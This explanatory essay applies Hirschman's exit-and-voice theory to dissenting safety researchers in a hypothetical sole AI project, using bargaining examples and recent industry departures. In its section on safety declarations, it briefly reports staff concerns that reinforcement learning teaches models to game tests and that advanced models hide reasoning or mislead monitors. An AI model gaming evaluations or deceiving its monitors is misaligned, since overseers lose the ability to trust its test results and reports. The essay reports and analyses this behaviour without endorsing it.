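# Loss of exit options for dissenting safety researchers in a sole AI project

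## What would a sole AI project change for the people who check its safety?

A sole AI project is a private or state-run organisation that does all the frontier AI development in a country or an alliance, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. It may still have foreign rivals. No such project exists as of December 2026, so any claim about how one would treat its staff is an inference from present-day AI companies, labour market research, the law and earlier secret programmes. How it would treat them matters because AI developers depend heavily on their own employees to find out whether a system is dangerous, and those employees sometimes disagree with their managers.

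A researcher who has spent two months testing a new model may think the results do not show that it is safe, while her managers have read the same results and want to go ahead. If she argues her case and loses in today's industry, she can resign and take a similar job with a competitor, where she will still have models of about the same quality to study. In a sole project, she would have to stay or give up frontier work.

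Disagreements of this sort already happen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the same reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders think the companies can fix the problem and others want training to stop. The employees are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many colleagues share their view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed part of the account. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, he wrote that the company had pushed back its releases and put off pre-training its next model (the first large stage of building one) by six weeks. It is not known whether staff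 objections caused the delay.

### The steps of a safety declaration

A safety declaration is a project's formal statement that a system is safe enough to train further, use or release. It is premature if the available evidence does not support it, even if the system turns out to be harmless. The process varies between developers, but in simplified form it goes from tests to interpretation, sign-off, a decision by leadership and a statement to outsiders.

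Staff test, for example, whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether it stays within the limits its operators set. A researcher who doubts the tests can ask for better ones or report an unwelcome result.

Then someone has to decide what the results mean, and honest people are most likely to disagree at this step. According to Daily Sabah's summary of Mills's article, staff worry about reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests and can therefore teach it to game them. They also worry that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. If the staff are right, a good score could mean either that the model is safe or that it has learnt what a safe answer looks like, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A written objection at this point takes little effort and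 probably does the most good, since managers can still order more tests.

Next, the people responsible for the tests and safeguards sign off. A researcher whose signature is required can withhold it, but if the rules let management ask a colleague to sign instead, refusing achieves little beyond leaving a record.

Company leaders make the decision. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies to an American president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person makes a choice that could harm millions, although with AI the harm comes later, when other people misuse the model. A dissenter who has lost the argument lower down can try to go past the chief executive to a board or a government, but companies are still building these routes. Six firms that signed a safety accord with the White House agreed to form an internal team and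 hire an external auditor by the end of December, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The last step is the statement to customers, regulators and the public. At this point, a dissenting researcher can openly contradict the statement or resign. A resignation is a public exit if the researcher openly gives reasons, and a silent exit otherwise. Outsiders learn nothing more about the evidence from a silent exit.

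All of these acts remain possible in a sole project, but they are riskier without a rival laboratory. A researcher who refuses to sign risks her job, and that risk is tolerable if another laboratory would hire her next month.

### Terms for the dissenter's choices

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, which is leaving an organisation in response to its decline or to disagreement with it, and voice, which is trying to change the organisation by objecting, from inside or outside. He argued that loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, delays exit and usually increases voice. He also argued that the possibility of leaving affects how far people object and how well managers listen. The credibility of a threat to leave depends on the person's outside option, the best position they could have after going.

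Economists call a labour market a monopsony when only one employer, or very few, can hire people with a given skill. A sole project would be a monopsonist for frontier AI research, so everyone who does that work would have worse alternatives if they quit.

Two further constraints are legal. A security clearance is a government's revocable permission to see classified information, and anyone who loses it cannot do a job that requires it. A nondisclosure duty is an obligation, under a contract or secrecy law, not to reveal what one learned at work, and it can continue after the job ends. Whistleblowing is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. The report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids punishing the insider for it.

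These constraints limit different choices. Monopsony makes it harder for researchers to leave but does not formally restrict what they say. A nondisclosure duty allows them to leave but forbids them to explain why. Clearance affects both choices, since the government that grants it can end a researcher's career by withdrawing it.

### Three forms of sole project

A sole project could come about in more than one way, and the researcher's position would differ accordingly.

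Competitors might fail, merge or sell themselves until one company remained, without anyone planning it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects to Amodei's proposals for regulation, arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot, Ya Libnan reports. If he is right, a safety law could itself reduce the number of competitors. The remaining company would still be a private employer under ordinary law, and it would silence dissenting researchers mainly through their contracts.

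A government might instead run the project or contract it out. If it hires several firms, a researcher can move between them, as she could if they were competitors. But if one government customer decides which systems are safe and grants everyone's clearance, she will still be subject to the decision she objects to after she changes firms.

*An international project to develop AGI*, a draft by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a multinational project in some detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites. Nine founding states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, would ban frontier training outside the project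 and contract the work to one or more companies. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Deploying a model would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

That rule would matter a good deal to a dissenter. Four of the nine founding governments could block a deployment, so she could try to persuade officials who did not answer to Washington. But the draft does not list further training as a major decision, although a supermajority would have to approve the general scaling policy that governs development. A declaration that a model was safe enough to train further might therefore never reach the governments most inclined to doubt it.

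The draft also bears on researchers' bargaining power before any project starts. Forethought argues that an international project would have the advantage of helping to recruit the best domestic researchers, who might be reluctant to work for a government project, and to secure their consent to arduous security measures. That reluctance would give researchers leverage, mostly before they joined. The draft favours the plan only tentatively, and its author has since grown more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve the problem of making AI safe.

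The table gives the constraints that would probably apply in each form. All of it is inference.

| | One surviving company | State-run or state-contracted project | Multinational project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other frontier employers | None at home; perhaps foreign firms | None at home; foreign work probably closed to people with clearances | None in any member state |
| Security clearance | Only for classified work | Probably for most technical staff | Probably, from one or more governments |
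| Nondisclosure duty | Mainly contract | Contract and secrecy law | Contract and possibly several countries' secrecy laws |
| Appeal outside the project | Regulators, courts, legislators, press | Officials and legislators cleared to hear it | Member governments |

### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which its publisher labels a rough research note, is the fullest public comparison of one project with several. It assesses how centralisation would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

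A sole project would have no domestic competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety for speed. For a safety researcher, this is the best argument for a sole project, because managers with no rival close behind can wait for her extra tests. Forethought doubts that the gain would be large. Teams inside the project might race one another, regulation could slow several companies without merging them, and China might speed up in response. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

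In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies "almost without fail" then take more interest in it. He has a stake in this account and gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. Still, any such influence through hiring depends on recruits having another company to turn down, so a sole project would remove it.

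Forethought worries most about the effect on power. With one project, fewer people would have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Forethought adds that a system with secret loyalties, one that covertly serves particular people, would probably be easier to build because fewer independent experts could detect it. Designers could write checks and balances into a single project, but these would rest on policy, which is easier to reverse than the pressure on competing companies to behave in certain ways to survive.

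Forethought's point here is about outside experts, but it also applies to insiders, because researchers at rival projects are the people who can judge the claims of a researcher who leaves and who might hire her. Without rivals, the public has fewer experts to ask, and experts inside the project have less reason to risk speaking out.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, though it might also attract more serious attacks. Better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would generally mean closer control over staff, including what they can take out of the building or talk about. Forethought does not count this control among the costs.

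The note concludes that the overall effect is very unclear and that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. It acknowledges that this could be wrong if, for example, only a single project can be made secure enough or regulation fails to slow the domestic race. It gives too little weight to the objection that, if a single badly built system could cause a catastrophe, every additional project adds another chance of building one. A reader who thinks that likely has good reason to prefer one careful project. But that reason holds only if the project is in fact careful, and its staff would be among the few people able to tell.

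Forethought also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but a second project can enter if revenues are more than double the cost of training. Antitrust law works against monopoly, and governments can get involved through defence contracts without merging projects.

### The position in December 2026

Several companies compete at the frontier. In *AI #195*, Zvi noted new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in mid-November, with the two leading models tied on one capability index and three points apart on another.

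Government control so far is light. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). By 16 October the task force had told laboratories to report incidents and had begun work against a 120-day deadline (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), which falls in mid-February 2027 if counted from that date.

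Proposals for more state control of AI vary widely in how far they would go. Gibbons reports that a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, but thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, takes the federal Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent for a larger public role and mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. With golden shares, dissenters could appeal to a government able to block such decisions, and rival employers would remain.

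In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes central control of AI and argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for it. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks even partial federal ownership stakes. The companies are asking for binding rules that presuppose several developers. On 30 November Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable systems may become.

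Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January, but that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. After Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Legal protection for them may be among the easier measures to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees what he calls less than clear signs of majorities large enough to override a veto of whistleblower protections for AI staff, which would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

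## How do leaving and objecting affect each other?

A whistleblower law would make it safer for an AI researcher to object, but it would not oblige her managers to act on the objection. Whether they act depends partly on what she can do if they ignore her. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two opposite effects of being able to leave. People who can easily leave often don't bother to object, but managers take an objection more seriously when it comes from someone who might leave. A sole project would leave its researchers no rival project to join, which would probably make them more inclined to object but make their objections easier to ignore.

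### The most worried people leave first

Hirschman began with the puzzle of why the Nigerian railways did not improve as they lost customers to lorries, even for bulky freight travelling hundreds of miles. Economists would have expected losing customers to push the managers to improve. But the state covered the railways' losses, so departures put little pressure on the managers, and the shippers who would have complained the loudest had already switched to lorries.

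Hirschman explained this by comparing a rise in price with a fall in quality. When a firm raises its price, the customers who value the product least leave first. When quality falls, the first to leave may be those who value it most, because they notice the decline early and would pay more for something better. They are also the customers most likely to complain. He thought the same thing happened to public schools when the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

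Similar sorting could happen in an AI company. Suppose ten people test a company's models, and the three who are most worried by the results resign and join a competitor. The seven who remain are less worried, so the company's next internal debate will be calmer even though the models haven't changed.

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978), a later article, discusses an extreme case from anthropology. Claude Lévi-Strauss had reported in 1944 that among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding, or bad at providing food, left and joined another band. Hirschman argued that this habit reinforces itself, because people who can walk away from a quarrel have little reason to develop a politics for settling it. The anthropologists reported little about whether the deserted bands improved. Hirschman guessed that a band that lost people after a dispute was probably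 glad to be rid of them, while one that lost them to a better-run neighbour was more likely to mend its ways. An AI company's managers could likewise be glad to see a dissenter resign, or could treat the resignation as a reason to improve.

Some managers benefit from departures. Hirschman wrote of the "lazy" monopoly, whose managers are content to perform badly and welcome a little competition because it relieves them of their most troublesome customers. He noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Colombia once paid its former presidents in pesos if they stayed and the same number of US dollars if they lived abroad, when a dollar was worth between five and ten pesos. The heads of a sole project could do something similar by funding comfortable university posts for their critics. This is conjecture, but a project with a few attractive exits might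 face less internal criticism than a project with none.

### Why it helps to be able to leave

Hirschman argued that being able to leave makes people less willing to object but makes their objections more effective, whether or not they mention leaving. He concluded that objecting works best when members can leave but do not find it easy or attractive to do so at the first sign of trouble.

Hirschman illustrated this with political parties. In a totalitarian one-party state, members can neither leave nor argue, and the leadership does as it likes. In a country with many parties, a member who dislikes a decision can easily switch to a similar party, so she has little reason to fight it. He thought party leaders would listen to their members most where there were only a few parties, different enough to make switching difficult but not impossible. He pointed to the lively internal quarrels of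 parties in two-party systems.

Today's frontier AI industry, with its handful of competing developers, looks a little like his preferred arrangement, although the companies may be so alike that researchers move between them too readily. A sole project would resemble the single party in that its members would have no other to join, but it need not resemble it in other ways. A project in a democracy could have courts, legislators and a free press around it, though these would not give researchers a second employer.

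In this scheme, loyalty makes people slower to leave without taking away the option. Hirschman drew a graph of how much voice a member uses as her disagreement with the organisation grows. At first she objects a little more as she disagrees more. When she reaches the point at which someone without any loyalty would leave, she stays but is unhappy about it. Hirschman recalled that German Communists who disliked the party line used to speak of having *Bauchschmerzen*, or bellyaches. She now tries harder to change the organisation's course, so her use of voice increases faster. If the disagreement keeps growing, she eventually threatens to leave, provided she thinks a threat would help. Her voice jumps at that point because the threat adds force to everything she has been saying. If she comes to disagree even more, her loyalty gives out and she leaves.

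Loyalty can be measured by the gap between the point at which a disloyal member would have left and the point at which a loyal one does. The leadership has most to fear from the loyal member between the time she first threatens to leave and the time she goes.

A safety researcher's disagreement might start with a test result that her managers explain away and end with a safety declaration that she cannot defend. In a sole project, she would put up with much more serious disagreement before leaving, because she would be giving up her field of work as well as her job. She might therefore spend a long time arguing hard. But she might never threaten to leave, since nobody would believe her.

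### The price of joining and the price of leaving

In a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, students who had to pass an embarrassing test to join a dull discussion group rated it more highly than students who had got in easily. Hirschman concluded that people who have gone through a lot to join an organisation will be slow to see its faults, because admitting them means admitting that joining wasn't worth it. He also predicted that once these members can no longer deny the organisation's decline, they will fight harder than anyone else to put it right. This was still a hypothesis, and his book included a design for an experiment to test it, drawn up with the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder.

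Joining a sole project would probably require years of specialised training, success against fierce competition and, if the state ran it, a long security investigation. If Hirschman's hypothesis holds, staff who had gone through this would be slow to recognise a premature safety declaration, then unusually forceful in objecting to it. Their objections could come too late if the decision to release a system took only a few weeks.

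Members can also face severe penalties for leaving. Hirschman had in mind families, tribes, churches, nations, gangs and totalitarian parties, which can punish a departing member with anything from the loss of lifelong friends to death. This power protects an organisation against threats of exit, because members will be afraid to threaten to leave as well as to leave. On his graph, the upward jump moves to the right and may disappear.

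Near the end of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman sorted organisations by how their members can respond to decline. Customers of a competitive business mostly leave. Members of a voluntary association can leave or object. People in a family, a church or a nation mostly object, because leaving is so hard, and people in a totalitarian party or a criminal gang can do neither without great danger. Nations and gangs are both hard to leave, and they differ mainly in how dangerous it is to object. A sole project would probably fall somewhere between the two. Where it fell would depend on what happened to the first few people who objected, because everyone else would be watching.

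### Nobody can resign from a public danger

Hirschman saw that people who stop using a public good still have an interest in its quality, unlike a customer who switches brands of toothpaste. Public goods affect everyone in a community whether or not they chose them, as national defence and the general level of education do. A parent who moves her child to a private school still has to live among people taught in the public schools. The same is true of harmful things that affect everyone in this way, which Hirschman called public evils.

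A safety researcher is in the parent's position. If she resigns from a project that then releases a dangerous system, the system can hurt her as much as it can hurt her former colleagues. Hirschman argued that the real choice in such cases is whether to object from inside or from outside, and that it makes sense to leave when she could do more from outside. A silent exit therefore achieves very little, since she gives up the inside position without using the outside one. To achieve more, she would have to leave publicly and keep arguing.

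This reasoning can also keep people in their posts far too long. If an organisation is doing serious harm and seems likely to do worse, a member who cares about the harm can always tell herself that she must stay to prevent it. This reason grows stronger as things get worse, even though the deterioration ought to make her leave. Hirschman was thinking of the American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War and did not resign over it. He thought that even a very small chance of influencing such important decisions was a strong incentive to stay, and that the White House had learnt to live with its dissenters by giving them a recognised role, which made their views predictable and easy to discount.

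Though critical of them, he suggested that when a great power is on a dangerous course, it may be good that some of its more enlightened officials are too spineless to resign, because someone sensible will still be in office when the worst crisis comes. The argument is uncomfortable. It is also hard to test, because an official who stays for twenty years and never prevents anything can still say that the crisis has not come yet.

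The argument for staying would be most persuasive in a sole project. A researcher at one of several companies knows that other people are working on safety elsewhere, and that she could join them. In a sole project, she could reasonably believe that she was one of very few people in the country able to spot a dangerous flaw, and that her replacement would be less worried than she was. Both beliefs might be true, but they would still be true after each premature safety declaration, so they could justify staying every time.

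### Are researchers like customers?

Hirschman wrote mainly about customers, members of associations and citizens, and staff differ from all of them. A company can dismiss a researcher for objecting, whereas a shop rarely bans a customer for complaining and a democracy cannot expel a citizen for voting against the government. A researcher who leaves also loses her income, and she has usually promised to keep secrets. But she knows far more about the product than any customer does, and her departure can hurt the company in a way that losing one customer does not.

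The theory can still reasonably be applied to employees. The officials who disagreed over Vietnam were employees, and Hirschman noted in 1978 that his book had dealt with the state mainly through officials like them. Other scholars soon applied his ideas to labour economics, where Richard Freeman and James Medoff used them to explain why unionised workers resign less often.

In a follow-up article that first appeared in 1974, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) conceded that he had underestimated how much people can lose by leaving, even when they feel no loyalty. His example was a firm that buys a specialised part from one of a few possible suppliers. The firm has spent time and money teaching the supplier what it needs and would have to do so again if it switched, so both sides have a reason to talk when something goes wrong. Similarly, when a researcher who has spent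 three years learning how one company's models behave leaves, some of that knowledge loses its value, even if a competitor hires her immediately.

The cost of being dismissed has no counterpart among Hirschman's customers, and it has to be added to the theory.

### East Germany in 1989

Hirschman revised his account of exit and voice in a 1993 essay on the end of East Germany. He thought most of that state's history fit his original view that exit weakens voice, much as releasing pressure weakens a hydraulic system. Well over two million people left for West Germany before East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Afterwards the East German government expelled some critics and let West Germany pay for the release of others. Poland's dissidents had no second Polish state to go to, and Poland had a much stronger opposition.

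In East Germany, exit and voice began to reinforce each other in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, and thousands of East Germans left through it. Their departure prompted others to demonstrate. In Leipzig, some demonstrators had been chanting that they wanted to get out, but soon far more were chanting that they were staying. The government opened the Wall in November.

Hirschman's explanation was that leaving had become public. People who might have slipped away alone met at the same borders and embassies, and the rest of the country saw them on television. This showed loyal citizens how many others had given up on the state, and that the government could no longer stop them from leaving.

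A resignation from an AI project would reduce criticism if it were quiet and isolated, but could prompt more if colleagues saw it and knew the reason. In a sole project, a resignation would be rare and therefore conspicuous, which would make it more likely to prompt criticism. Nondisclosure duties would make this less likely by hiding the reason. The comparison with East Germany is limited because the East Germans who left had a rich country waiting to take them in, and a researcher leaving a sole project would have no equivalent place to go.

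### A threat as a calculation

Readers have long complained that Hirschman's prose makes it hard to tell exactly what he predicts. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns his ideas into a game between a government and a citizen. In its simplest form, the government takes away something worth 1 to the citizen. She can leave, which is worth E to her, put up with the loss, which is worth 0, or object, which subtracts c from whatever she ends up with. If she objects, the government either gives back what it took or refuses. If it refuses, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The government gains L if she stays.

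Solving such a game starts with the last move. After a refusal, the citizen will leave only if E is greater than 0. If the government expects her to leave, refusing would let it keep 1 but lose L, so it gives in only if L is greater than 1. She will object only if winning, which is worth 1 − c to her, is better than leaving at once. So objecting works only when the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss, would rather object and win than leave at once, and matters more to the government than what it took.

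A government that depends on a citizen and knows they could leave will avoid taking anything from them in the first place. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments, even Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could move its money abroad, so the family had no need to complain. This makes silence hard to interpret. If an AI company's safety staff never object, their managers may be ignoring them, or may already be avoiding anything that would make them leave.

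An earlier model, Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), has much the same logic. It treats voice as members' capacity to take part in setting policy. Building that capacity takes effort, but it gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. The model also allows leaders to suppress voice.

In an invented example, a researcher believes that her project's leadership is about to issue a premature safety declaration. Each side wants to lose as little as possible, and both know all the numbers, which are in arbitrary units. The leadership would lose 5 by delaying the declaration for more tests and 8 if she left. She would lose 1, in time and goodwill, by objecting, and 6 by staying on under the declaration, because she would have to live with it and share the blame.

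Suppose the researcher would lose 3 by leaving and 6 by staying. If the leadership ignored her objection, she would leave. The leadership would lose 8 if she left but only 5 if it gave in, so it gives in, and she loses only 1, from objecting. Now suppose she would lose 9 by leaving. The leadership knows she would stay if ignored, so it has no reason to give in. She expects this, and objecting would raise her loss from 6 to 7, so she says nothing.

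A threat to resign can also fail because the leadership has too little to lose. Suppose that the researcher again loses 3 by leaving, but the leadership now loses only 3 if she goes. Her threat would be credible, but it would fail because the leadership would rather lose her than accept a delay. Objecting first would only add 1 to her losses, so she resigns without objecting.

| Cost to her of leaving | Cost to leadership of losing her | What she would do if ignored | Outcome |
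|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Leave | Leadership delays the declaration |
| 9 | 8 | Stay | She keeps quiet and the declaration goes out |
| 3 | 3 | Leave | She resigns quietly and the declaration goes out |

With the leadership's loss held at 8, the example reproduces Hirschman's condition that exit must be possible but not too easy. If she would lose less than 1 by leaving, she would leave without objecting. If she would lose between 1 and 6, she would object and win, and if she would lose more than 6, she would keep quiet.

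A sole project would probably move her from the first row towards the second by removing the other employers. It might also move her towards the third, because her departure would not strengthen a rival and the project could choose her replacement from everyone else who wanted to do frontier work. But a knowledgeable and disgruntled former employee is a security risk, so leaders who are anxious about leaks might pay a lot to keep her.

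Leaders seldom know exactly how much a researcher would lose by resigning, so they have to judge the chance that she will go. In the example, they should give in when that chance multiplied by 8 is more than 5, which means when it is above 62.5 per cent. In a competitive industry she can keep her managers guessing about offers from elsewhere, but in a sole project they would know there were none.

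She might also have allies. In the third row, the leadership would lose 3 if one researcher left and 6 if two did, assuming the losses add up. Since 6 is more than it would lose from the delay, two researchers would win by threatening to leave together. Allies don't help in the second row, where none of them would leave.

### The case for a closed exit

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a political scientist's reappraisal of Hirschman fifty years after his book, rejects the conclusion that people without an exit have no power. It argues that the formal models leave out the most important part of politics, which is how people come to act together at all. The models of Clark and colleagues and of Gehlbach start with groups that are already organised, but people organise most readily when they can't leave.

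The article takes its main illustration from the political scientist Luis Medina. A dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. People can't do without water or buy it cheaper elsewhere, so the increase would hit everyone at once and no one could escape it alone. Each person therefore has reason to think that others will join a protest, and a small protest can quickly become very large. Social ties, which grow where people stay put, also help people protest.

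On this account, an organisation's leaders can be responsive when leaving is very easy, because people go, and when leaving is nearly impossible, because people band together. In the wide zone between, leaving is too hard to be a ready answer but not hard enough to make anyone organise, and most people neither leave nor object. The philosopher Brian Barry pointed out in 1974 that Hirschman had neglected this possibility. Whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions, so a person can do both or neither.

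Applied to AI, this is the strongest argument that a sole project would be good for dissent. Competition among a few similar employers falls in the middle zone, so the present industry may already be bad at producing useful resignations or objections. A sole project would keep its most worried researchers inside, where the information is. Their only way to deal with their worries would be to change the project, and they would have years to get to know and trust one another.

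The bargaining example, with some changes, shows why this might work. In the third row, the leadership does not mind losing her, so threats are useless and she can only try to persuade. She loses 1 by objecting. If she would lose 3 by leaving, she will go if she fails to persuade them, so success would save her 3, and objecting is worthwhile only if her chance of success is better than one in three. If she would lose 9 by leaving, she will stay whatever happens, and success would save her 6, so she should object if the chance is better than one in six. Closing the exit makes her readier to speak because she has more to lose from a bad decision that she can't escape.

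The argument weakens once objecting can get her dismissed. If she would have left after a refusal anyway, dismissal leaves her no worse off. If she would have stayed, she loses 9 instead of 6. If a failed objection is more likely than not to get her dismissed, she needs a better chance of success than a researcher who is free to leave, for whom one in three is enough, and so the closed exit makes her more cautious. The figures are made up, but the reason behind them is general. The only employer in a field has a much more frightening punishment than an employer with rivals, and can use it against people who merely speak up.

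*Taking Voice Seriously* avoids this problem by assuming that people lose a modest, fixed amount by using voice, however much they would lose by exit. That is a fair simplification for citizens of a democracy, who have a secret ballot and cannot lose their citizenship for complaining, but a poor one for employees, because what they risk by speaking depends on what they would face if they were sacked. The article's examples also involve large groups, such as everyone in a city who pays for water. A project might have only a few dozen people who understand a particular safety test, and managers can reassign that many. However, people in a small group who all know each other can organise without much trouble.

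None of this has been properly tested. *Taking Voice Seriously* ends by calling for experiments and observational studies of how people choose between leaving, objecting and keeping quiet, and of how organisations respond as leaving becomes harder. For now, the case for a closed exit is plausible only for a project in which people can object without risking their careers.

### When leaders want to know

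In every example so far, the leadership knows what it wants and the researcher tries to stop it. But often the leadership doesn't know whether the system is safe, in which case she can change its mind without making any threats.

Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would mean a loss of 40 for the leaders, that a delay would mean a loss of 5 whether or not the system is safe, and that the extra tests would find and fix any fault. At first the leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, so the expected loss from releasing it is 2 and they go ahead. Then the researcher shows them evidence that raises the chance to 25 per cent. The expected loss is now 10, so they delay. They would do so even if she had no other job to go to, because delaying is in their own interest.

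Hirschman's 1974 follow-up gives a reason to expect objections to be especially useful in AI safety. He distinguished goods such as oranges, where buyers know what they like, from services such as child care, which people want before anyone is sure what good quality is. Producers of such services need educating as much as their customers need protecting, and they can learn from detailed objections, whereas a silent departure conveys almost nothing. Similarly, he argued that patients with vague complaints do better to stay with their doctor and help him work out what is wrong than to leave at the first disappointment. Frontier AI developers are under pressure to make systems safe before anyone knows quite how to do it or how to measure it. They can learn which test is misleading from a written objection, but a resignation shows them only that someone is unhappy.

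Competition can hide discontent. Hirschman observed that when several suppliers are equally unsatisfactory, unhappy customers may move from one to another, so each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and doesn't notice the problem. Safety researchers could move among AI companies in the same way. They could not do this in a sole project, so such movement would not keep its leaders from noticing the researchers' discontent.

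He also thought people object more willingly when the public interest is involved. Customers who dislike a food's taste just stop buying it, but a health hazard makes them protest. Some people in that position stop seeing protest as a burden and start wanting to do it. In the bargaining example, objecting would be no burden to a researcher like that, or even a benefit, so she would speak up with no hope of winning. A project with a few such people might get its warnings even if they couldn't leave and speaking up were risky.

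Leaders who need information sometimes create ways to get it. *Taking Voice Seriously* cites a 2020 study by Ahmed and Stasavage, which found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to tell how much tax the peasants could bear. Even an exploitative ruler did not want to take the grain that peasants needed for planting. A sole project's leaders might have a similar motive to seek information, since an accident would ruin them too.

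But the motive is only as strong as the leaders' share of the damage. If an unsafe release would cause them a loss of 10 and everyone else a loss of 30, the same evidence puts their expected loss at 2.5, which is less than they would lose by delaying, so they go ahead. They also have to believe the researcher. If they think she objects to everything, her evidence won't bring their estimate close to 25 per cent. Actually resigning is one way to convince them, because she gives up a lot by doing it, and the fewer alternatives she has, the more convincing it is. In a sole project her resignation would be very convincing, but she could do it only once.

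## Does the freedom to leave restrain AI companies today?

Hirschman's theory implies that managers listen better to people who could leave. Researchers have been leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over safety for about six years, and those who wanted another job in the field seem to have found one without much difficulty. Their departures have drawn attention to the risks and encouraged colleagues to speak up. Cases where a company reversed a decision about a system because someone resigned are much harder to find. The threat to leave that most clearly worked came in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff used it against the board that oversaw the company.

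### Where the leavers went

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic, a competitor. By some accounts, they had first tried to push out Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over safety, but Anthropic disputes this.

Their company later gave other OpenAI dissenters somewhere to go. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work.

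| Who | Left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and others | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Pressed for regulation from outside |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Did independent policy research |
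| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Turned to writing and poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, spring 2026 | Joined Anthropic |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Joined METR |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Chose METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Left the industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, about 1 October 2026 | Published an essay in *The Atlantic* |

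There are few figures on how often safety researchers change companies, and the table contains only departures that reached the news. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 give a rough indication of turnover. Of the 29 authors who worked at the company when the papers appeared, only five were still there in October 2024, though the count may include some people twice. It also includes people who left for ordinary reasons and doesn't record where people went, so it can't show how many researchers moved to a rival because they disagreed with OpenAI.

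The best evidence of the options open to a dissenter is Engels' departure from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) reports that he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI when he left. He chose METR, a non-profit that tests frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, because he thought the stakes were high.

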